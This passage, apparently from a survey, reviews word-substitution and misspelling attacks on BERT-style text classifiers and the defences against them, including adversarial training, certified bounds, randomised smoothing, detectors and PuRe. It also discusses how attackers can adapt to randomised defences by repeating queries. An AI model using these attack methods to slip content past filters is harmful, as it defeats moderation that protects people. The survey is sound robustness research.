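An attacker may not need all four. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone altering an illegal copy of a document to get it past a filter can leave obvious edits, because the people who download it don't mind them.

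A substitution that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label too, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for asking people to judge similarity. People tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. The researchers instead asked people how far they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning."

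The researchers used 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each example, viewing the original and altered passages side by side with the differences highlighted. They rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the altered passage kept its meaning. The researchers proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

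TextFooler's average on MR was 3.37, or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported on the same dataset. The wording of the question may explain much of the gap. The studies also used examples that had fooled different models, an LSTM in Jin and colleagues' study and BERT in Morris and colleagues', and only the second study is known to have highlighted the changes.

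The workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. An average answer near 3 can therefore come from a mix of workers who thought the meaning had survived and workers who thought it had not.

The researchers checked grammar with LanguageTool, a free program. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural noun, which LanguageTool found 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. For example, TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

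Workers looked at a mixture of original MR sentences and TextFooler's versions and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and mistook 43% of the altered sentences for originals.

### Stricter limits, far fewer successes

Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that would satisfy human judges. They asked people about pairs of words and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement, well above TextFooler's original limit. They generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98, the level at which judges on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. The new attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler but also rejects any edit that adds an error LanguageTool can find.

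The table compares the two attacks on BERT. The meaning ratings are out of 5.

| Dataset | TextFooler: success | Meaning | TFAdjusted: success | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 3.41 | 13.9% | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 3.05 | 5.3% | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 3.37 | 10.6% | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | – | 7.2% | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | – | 14.8% | – |

TextFooler's success rates on the three review datasets probably come from its original paper, since they match the rates reported there, whereas TFAdjusted ran in TextAttack. That difference does not explain the drop, because when the researchers ran both sets of limits in TextAttack on MR, the success rate still fell from 91.1% to 10.6% under the strict limits. Switching to a better search, a genetic one, raised the strict-limit rate only to 12.0% and took about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27.

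The limit on word similarity had the largest effect on TFAdjusted's success rate. TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews without that limit, 45.0% without the limit on sentence similarity, and 15.0% without the grammar check.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to these attacks when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar. But Berger and colleagues found that a word has fewer than one permitted replacement on average at a word-similarity threshold of 0.9, so many attacks may have failed because they had almost no replacements to try. Hauser and colleagues add that the limits exclude swaps with lower similarity scores that people considered valid. The low success rates therefore show that TextFooler depended heavily on loose limits, but they are weaker evidence of how BERT would handle a wider range of good paraphrases.

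### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, but they had people judge individual word swaps rather than whole texts. The swaps came from four attacks on AG's News items and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, people judged 100 word pairs in isolation and another 100 inside an 11-word fragment of the text. They rated whether each swap preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

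| Attack | Average, word alone | Average, in fragment | Above 5, in fragment | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS did nearly as well as TextFooler when people saw only the original word and its substitute, but much worse when they also saw the surrounding text fragment. With the fragment, people could probably tell when a WordNet synonym had the wrong sense. BAE had the lowest scores, even though it requires the altered sentence to be highly similar to the original.

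To get from swaps to whole attacks, the researchers assumed that an attack is valid only if every swap in it is valid, and that the swaps are independent. The estimated share of valid attacks is then

p(valid attack) = Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of swaps that people accepted. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 5.8%, and one with nine swaps about three in a million. The estimate of 4% therefore comes almost entirely from attacks that changed one or two words.

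This rule is harsh on long texts. If eight of nine swaps in a review are good synonyms and the ninth is slightly off, most readers would probably think the review means much the same, but the attack is invalid under the rule. The independence assumption may also make the estimate too low, because some texts are easier to paraphrase than others. Suppose people accept 48% of the swaps in half of the texts and none in the other half. The overall share is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-swap attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%.

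Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too generous, because people become less likely to accept a text as the changes add up. They also say that workers who compare two long texts may ignore the details. That is a fair objection to judging whole texts, but a short fragment leaves out the rest of the review, which might make the reviewer's opinion clear.

The workers' judgments also depended on the instructions. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, perhaps because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note that gave this pair as an example of a change in meaning.

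The exact 96% to 99% figure depends on these choices. The ratings behind it are stronger evidence, because people rejected about three quarters of the swaps made by TextFooler, the best-scoring attack, even when they saw the surrounding words.

### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet instead of human judges to check the 26,600 words swapped in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model trained on AG's News. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word's sense in the text, 75% were synonyms for another sense, and about 4% were other forms of the original word.

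Chiang and Lee illustrate the difference with "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense of pushing for something, so only "commend" counts as correct. But a reader would still take "I highly advocate it" as praise, though it is awkward, so a synonym for the wrong sense is not always a serious error. Chiang and Lee also used software to identify which sense each text used, and such software makes mistakes.

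They next examined where other attacks get their candidates. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News, they collected 30 candidates from three sources and counted how many belonged to each type.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
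| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These are lists of candidates, so they don't show which words the attacks finally chose. WordNet is also an incomplete guide to which words can replace each other. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that no one judged the large group in the last column, though they consider most of its words unrelated to the originals. Leaving the original word visible helps BERT propose synonyms, as BERT-Attack's developers had argued, but BERT still proposes very few.

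The constraints would have to reject the bad candidates, and Chiang and Lee found that they often fail to:

- **Word similarity** separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly (0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It was much worse at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms (0.63).
- **Sentence similarity** fell about as much when antonyms replaced words as when synonyms did. Even random common words left the average score at roughly 0.80 or more after up to ten swaps.
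- **LanguageTool** reported an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where the researchers had deliberately put 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted adds no grammatical errors, but this means only that the grammar checker LanguageTool found none. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of TFAdjusted's edits are ungrammatical changes to a word's ending. Requiring high similarity between the original word and its replacement favours such edits, because two forms of a word are often closer together in the embeddings than two synonyms.

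In one of TFAdjusted's examples, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Changes of this kind usually preserve the meaning, and here the advice to the reader is the same, so BERT made a real error.

### A label can survive a loss of meaning

An attack can change many details of a review without changing whether it is positive or negative, which is all a sentiment classifier has to decide. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a review that calls a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", reversing the phrase's meaning, and a RoBERTa classifier switched its prediction to positive. People who read the whole altered review gave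 it the lowest possible sentiment score, so the classifier was wrong.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to judge texts altered by nine word substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants first labelled original and altered texts without knowing which was which. They later saw other altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning had been preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The table leaves out one attack, a variant of the genetic attack.

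| Texts | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| Swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
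| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |

For the first three attacks in the table, people recognised the sentiment almost as often as in the originals, although they thought much of the meaning was lost. For BAE and CLARE, they did little better than guessing between two labels. The three attacks that take words from a language model were among the five with the lowest label accuracy.

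These results are less favourable to BERT-Attack than its developers' check on IMDB, where people's accuracy fell by only six points. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, which leave less unaltered text to make the sentiment clear. They also used TextAttack's recipe, which has no antonym filter. They included as many heavily altered texts as lightly altered ones, so these texts may have scored lower for meaning than an attack's usual output would. The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label.

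A stricter test of labels rejects far more texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark for language models, had five people label each altered text and kept it only if at least four agreed on a label that matched the original. On SST-2, the benchmark left out an average of 85.8% of the altered texts. The four-vote rule accounts for some of this. If each person labels an ordinary review correctly 89% of the time, about one in ten unaltered reviews would also fail.

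TextFooler's success rate depends on what the altered text has to preserve. It fooled BERT on 86.6% of MR reviews. If 92% of those kept their label, as Jin and colleagues found for reviews altered to fool an LSTM, it caused a real error in about 80% of cases. Under Morris and colleagues' limits, which aim to preserve the full meaning, its success rate is 10.6%. The critics' evidence shows that most altered texts lose some of their meaning, but it does not show that the model's new answers were correct.

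This defence is much weaker for sentence pairs, because whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single detail. Even in the developers' own checks, labels changed or people's accuracy fell much more often on SNLI and MultiNLI than on reviews.

### When people choose the words

People might preserve meaning better than the attacks do if the attacks fail because they choose words badly. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool RoBERTa by changing individual words in 170 IMDB reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers could not add or delete words. They saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its confidence.

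The participants fooled RoBERTa on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in an earlier exercise where they could ignore meaning and grammar. The researchers then asked other people to rate the sentiment of the altered reviews.

| Who chose the words | Fooled RoBERTa | Of these, kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
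| Swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Faster genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment, and the crowdworkers' figure leaves out the queries needed to find the important words.

The crowdworkers succeeded while preserving the review's sentiment on roughly 28% of the total, which is weaker support for the attacks than the 48.8% suggests. It still shows that people can find word swaps that cause real errors with very few queries. They might have found more with the thousands of attempts that the programs had.

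The crowdworkers' poor score for preserving sentiment also shows how difficult the task is. They had clear instructions and understood the reviews, yet often changed the sentiment when trying to fool the classifier. In most comparisons, their successful edits did not read significantly more or less naturally than the programs'. Mozes and colleagues suggest that replacing one word at a time may be too restrictive, and that attacks on whole phrases might preserve meaning better.

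### Misspellings keep the meaning but can look odd

Misspellings avoid most of these problems. Morris and colleagues note that a typo preserves the meaning as long as readers can work out the intended word. The human checks on HotFlip and TextBugger support this, although some of TextBugger's edits were word swaps.

Readers may notice character edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their study because they considered them easy to detect and possible to undo with a spelling checker. However, participants in the TextBugger study missed most of its edits, and how noticeable a typo is probably depends on the text. A few more typos may not attract attention in online comments, which already contain many, but they would stand out in a news report.

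Word swaps are not necessarily harder to notice than typos. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected that 60.3% of the texts with swapped words had been altered, and when they knew how many words had changed, they identified about half of them. Being noticed is a bigger problem for someone who wants a fake review to look genuine than for someone who wants to get an insult past an automatic filter, because readers can still understand an insult when they notice a typo in it.

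## How well did defences work?

Most defences made attacks less successful, but few came close to stopping them. Training on adversarial examples usually helped somewhat, but occasionally it did not help at all. Some methods can prove that no attack using a fixed list of substitutions will change a prediction. Several of the best results come from tests in which the attacker did not take the defence into account.

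### Retraining on adversarial examples

The simplest defence is to run an attack on the training texts, give the altered texts their original labels, and train on both versions. Four teams tried this with their own attacks and got very different results.

Ebrahimi and colleagues reported the largest drop in attack success. They flipped up to a fifth of the characters in each training text, which lowered HotFlip's success rate on AG's News from 98.16% to 69.32%. The classifier's error rate on unaltered news also fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Adding noise to the character embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues had done with word embeddings, lowered the success rate only to 87.43%, and training on texts with random character changes lowered it only to 95.63%.

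In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues also achieved a partial defence by fine-tuning BERT further on adversarial examples from the MultiNLI training set. Its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while its ordinary accuracy barely changed (85.1% before, 84.6% after). The attack still succeeded on about 73% of the sentence pairs that the retrained model had classified correctly.

Retraining on TextFooler's examples helped less. After Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on them, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of the words on MR, up from 16.7%.

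Retraining had no effect on the genetic attack. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the IMDB training set and trained a new LSTM from scratch. It classified nearly all the added reviews correctly, but the attack worked as well as before on test reviews. Alzantot and colleagues took this as a sign that their adversarial examples were varied. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 reviews were too few, since the training set already had 25,000 and the model could memorise the additions.

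Incorrect labels may also limit what a model can learn. Jin and colleagues gave every adversarial example its original label, although they knew that some swaps change the correct label. A model trained on the swap of "kid" for "girl", for example, would learn that a sentence about a kid implies one about a girl.

### Fixed examples and fresh ones

HotFlip was fast enough to make new adversarial examples throughout training. The other three teams made a fixed set of examples by attacking a model they had already trained. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, call the first method adversarial training and the second adversarial retraining.

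A fixed set of adversarial examples contains only inputs that the old model got wrong. The retrained model may get all of these right and still have other weaknesses, which an attacker can find by running the attack again. When the examples are made during training, each one targets the current model.

To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient for each training text and made all the best flips at once. They think their retrained model still failed so often mainly because it faced the full beam search at test time instead.

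Hauser and colleagues tried both kinds of training on BERT, along with a faster method that uses random word swaps. The table shows how often TextFooler succeeded afterwards, with training times in brackets.

| Training data | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 85.0% (19 minutes) | 90.5% (32 minutes) |
| Plus a fixed set of TextFooler examples | 56.2% (45 hours) | 95.1% (57 hours) |
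| Plus examples made during training | 34.5% (160 hours) | 59.5% (108 hours) |
| Plus random word swaps | 52.4% (5.5 hours) | 29.8% (9 hours) |

The fixed sets were large (103,026 examples for AG's News and 179,335 for Yelp), so size alone does not explain why the Yelp set failed. Hauser and colleagues suspect that its examples were too easy. Small edits to Yelp reviews are enough to fool BERT, and 26% of the Yelp examples differed from the originals by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG's News.

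Fresh examples did better on both datasets, but their freshness may not be the only reason. They came from a different, faster attack, and models trained on them for 12 epochs (passes through the training data) on AG's News and five on Yelp, compared with two for the fixed sets.

Training on more adversarial examples eventually brings little further benefit. In a 2025 paper proposing a defence called PuRe, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with up to four adversarial versions of each sentence. Attack success generally fell as they added versions, but by the third or fourth the improvement was small.

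### Training on one attack and facing another

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on DeepWordBug's typos, which take little compute to generate, could help a model resist word substitution attacks. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one epoch on ordinary texts and four on adversarial ones. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Trained on | TextFooler | PWWS |
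|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary texts | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary texts | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 43.2% | 45.0% |

Training on typos helped much less than training on word swaps, even when it was extended from five epochs to 20. The vectors that DistilBERT computes for texts with DeepWordBug's typos were closer together than those for texts with TextFooler's word swaps, so more typos may have given the model more examples of much the same kind.

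TextFooler's examples also protected the model against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a different source. However, both attacks replace important words one at a time, so this result does not show that the protection would extend to inserted words or rewritten sentences.

### Correcting misspellings before classification

Misspellings can be corrected before the classifier processes the text. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading program on successful adversarial examples, it eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's but only 7.3% of TextFooler's, which contain real words.

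Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a separate network to recover the intended words from typos chosen to cause errors, which ordinary spelling checkers are not designed to handle. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters does not change the representation. For other typos, it also uses the surrounding words. If it cannot recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word, or use a second recogniser trained on a larger vocabulary.

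A BERT sentiment classifier was 90.3% accurate before the attack. Changing one well-chosen character per sentence lowered its accuracy to 45.8%, and the word recogniser brought it back to 75%. This was better than adversarial training or standard spelling checkers.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that a more accurate recogniser does not always make a safer system. Suppose one recogniser turns ten different typos of "awful" into ten different wrong words, while another turns them all into the same wrong word. The second can be safer even if it makes mistakes more often, because it gives the attacker only one chance to fool the classifier instead of ten.

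*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that groups words with their possible misspellings and gives the classifier only a code for each group. If "computer" and "comptuer" share a code, switching between them cannot affect the prediction. A sentence and all its permitted misspellings produce only a small set of coded sentences, so a program can check them all and establish for certain whether any permitted misspelling would change the prediction.

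It is difficult to decide how large to make the groups. "Bst" could be a misspelling of "best" or "bit", so grouping every typo with all the words it could come from would soon merge words with different meanings. Smaller groups preserve more information but let the attacker choose between more codes.

With these codes, BERT averaged 71.3% accuracy on six language tasks, even against the worst permitted combination of typos. A system that used a typo corrector from earlier work averaged only 35.3%, even against a simple greedy attack. The corrector had performed much better when the attacker could change one character per sentence than when typos could appear throughout the text.

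### Proving that no listed swap works

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, because a better search might succeed. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no permitted substitution can change the prediction. A 100-word review may have too many altered versions to check one by one, so the proof has to cover them all together.

Jia and colleagues, who developed the faster genetic attack, did this with interval bound propagation. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take under any combination of permitted swaps. Here is an invented example with a two-word review, "good film", and two numbers for each word:

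| Original word | Permitted words and their vectors | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good (0.8, 0.3), nice (0.6, 0.5), fine (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| film | film (0.1, 0.2), movie (0.2, 0.2) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Suppose the classifier doubles the first sum, subtracts the second, and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the classifier must label all six versions of the review positive. For a deeper network, the method repeats the calculation at each layer, using one layer's ranges to compute the next layer's.

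The bound of 0.5 is cautious, since the worst real version, "nice film", scores 0.7. The calculation combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "nice", as if they belonged to one word. These errors grow from layer to layer, and an ordinary network's final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to have a low worst-case loss within these bounds.

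On IMDB, their best model was 75% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 8% for an ordinary model and 35% for one trained on randomly altered reviews. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) independently developed a similar method in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* and applied it to character flips as well as synonyms.

Interval bounds work best on small networks. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets, which excluded BERT, then the most important model to defend.

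### Certification by random substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used randomised smoothing to certify BERT. The method makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy with random choices from lists of similar words, and outputs the class the model predicts most often. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works with models of any size or design.

The guarantee depends on how much the lists for two synonyms overlap. Suppose the model labels 95% of the random copies of a review positive, and an attacker replaces "good" with "nice". If the two words' lists have the same length and share 80% of their entries, the swap affects at most 20% of the random copies. The positive share can then fall by at most 20 percentage points, to 75%, so the model still classifies the review as positive.

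After two such swaps, the shared part is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the positive share is at least 59%. After three, the lower bound falls to 46%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The real procedure also has to allow for sampling error, because it estimates the 95% from a limited number of copies.

SAFER certified a larger share of IMDB reviews than interval bounds did. Like them, it covers only substitutions on its own lists, so it guarantees nothing if the attacker adds a word, misspells one, or uses an unlisted synonym. It also does not check whether a listed swap preserves the correct label. If a list wrongly includes "enthusiastic" as a replacement for "amateurish", the guarantee requires the model to ignore a real change in meaning.

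Wang and colleagues tested SAFER against ordinary attacks in 2025 and found almost no benefit. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 7.6% with SAFER and 6.3% without any defence. TextFooler could use words outside SAFER's lists, which may partly explain the result. Another possible reason is that the test left out the vote over random copies. The researchers' timing table shows SAFER classifying texts as fast as an undefended model, which would be surprising if it classified many copies of each. But the same table seems to swap SAFER's improvement with another defence's, so the timings may be mixed up too.

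### Random swaps without a guarantee

Hauser and colleagues also used random substitutions but aimed for practical protection instead of proof. During training, they used gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text, not counting stop words. They replaced these words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings and trained on both the original and altered texts. They favoured less similar neighbours because the attacks tend to choose those.

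This is the "random word swaps" row in the training table above. On Yelp, it worked better than training on examples from real attacks and took a small fraction of the computation.

The researchers then added a second step at classification. They made eight copies of the text, replaced 40% of the words in each at random (again excluding stop words), and added up the model's scores for the copies. An adversarial example depends on a particular combination of words, which random replacements tend to disrupt. With both steps, TextFooler's success rate fell to 3.9% on AG's News and 4.4% on Yelp, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point. Four copies worked nearly as well as eight.

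The second step needs the first. Without the special training, random replacement lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on AG's News from 94.6% to 87.9%.

These figures may overstate the defence's strength, because the defence used the same similarity limit for its random words as the attacker. The researchers also restricted PWWS and BERT-Attack to words within this limit. Without any defence, this lowered the success rate on AG's News from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS and from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack. The defence then lowered the rates of these much weaker attacks to 2.6% and 3.7%.

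TextFooler also became weaker when Hauser and colleagues made its similarity check compare each altered version with the original text instead of with the previous version. Its success rate against undefended BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. On AG's News, this correction reduced the success rate more than any of the training methods in the table did.

### Detecting unusual words

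A defender can also try to detect and reject altered texts. Word frequency is a useful clue because many attacks replace common words with rare ones, whose meaning the model has had little chance to learn. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on AG's News, the words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements 18 times.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2021) describes a method that replaces the rare words in a text with more common words of similar meaning and runs the classifier again. If the score of the originally predicted class falls by more than a set amount, the method flags the text as adversarial.

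The method detected altered film reviews with an F1 score of up to 91.4% when used with a RoBERTa classifier. A high F1 score means that a detector catches most of the altered texts and raises few false alarms.

The detector should have more trouble with attacks that choose common words. The words that BERT-Attack inserted in AG's News had a median of 344 occurrences, not far below the median of 585 for the words they replaced. An attacker who knew about the detector could also set a minimum frequency for replacements.

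### PuRe removes a shared direction

PuRe takes a different approach from these defences because it uses no adversarial examples, synonym lists or random words. BERT's last layer produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the vectors in a text tend to point partly in the same direction. PuRe finds the direction that accounts for most of their combined length and removes it:

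X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ,

where each row of X is one token's vector and v is a vector of length one in the dominant direction. For example, if a text has only two tokens, with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). PuRe then combines the remaining vectors into one for the whole text, and BERT trains in the usual way with this step included.

Wang and colleagues suggest that very common words lie mostly along the dominant direction, and that attackers can exploit this predictable pattern. The table shows some of their results for BERT on SST-2. The third row gives results for training with adversarial noise added to the embeddings, using projected gradient descent.

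| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| SAFER | 91.8% | 7.6% | 32.6% | 14.1% |
| Noise on embeddings | 91.2% | 12.6% | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |

PuRe raised accuracy under TextFooler nearly fivefold and took only 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary BERT. But TextFooler still succeeded on two thirds of the sentences that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 2.3% to 17.2%.

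The improvement was also much smaller for Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. When PuRe removed one direction, the model's accuracy rose from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler and did not change under PWWS. Removing three directions raised it to 13.2% under TextFooler and from 16.9% to 21.9% under PWWS. The researchers tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and all three attacks date from 2018 or 2019.

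### Why the attack must adapt to the defence

The success rate against a defended model can be misleading if the attacker never interacts with the defence. Hauser and colleagues ran their attacks on the trained model alone and applied the defence's random replacements only to the finished adversarial examples. They acknowledge that a real black-box attacker would query the complete system, including the defence. They expected the system to remain hard to fool because random changes would make it harder to find the important words, but they left testing this to future work.

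An attacker who can test several examples against the complete system may succeed more often than one who submits a single example. Suppose, for illustration, that random replacement restores the correct prediction for 90% of finished adversarial examples. An attacker who submits one example per review then succeeds 10% of the time. If the attacker instead makes 20 different examples for each review and keeps any that fool the system, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. Independence overstates the attacker's chances because some reviews will resist every attempt, but the success rate could still exceed 10%.

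An attacker can also adapt to a randomised defence by submitting the same text several times and averaging the scores, which makes the effect of each edit easier to see. This takes more queries, but the attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters.

PuRe also uses randomness, in a fast method for estimating the dominant direction. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% with this method and 24.5% with an exact calculation. Wang and colleagues speculate that unpredictable outputs make attacks harder to construct. If so, some of PuRe's advantage could disappear against an attacker who averages repeated queries. Their main experiments used TextAttack's default settings, which do not include such averaging.
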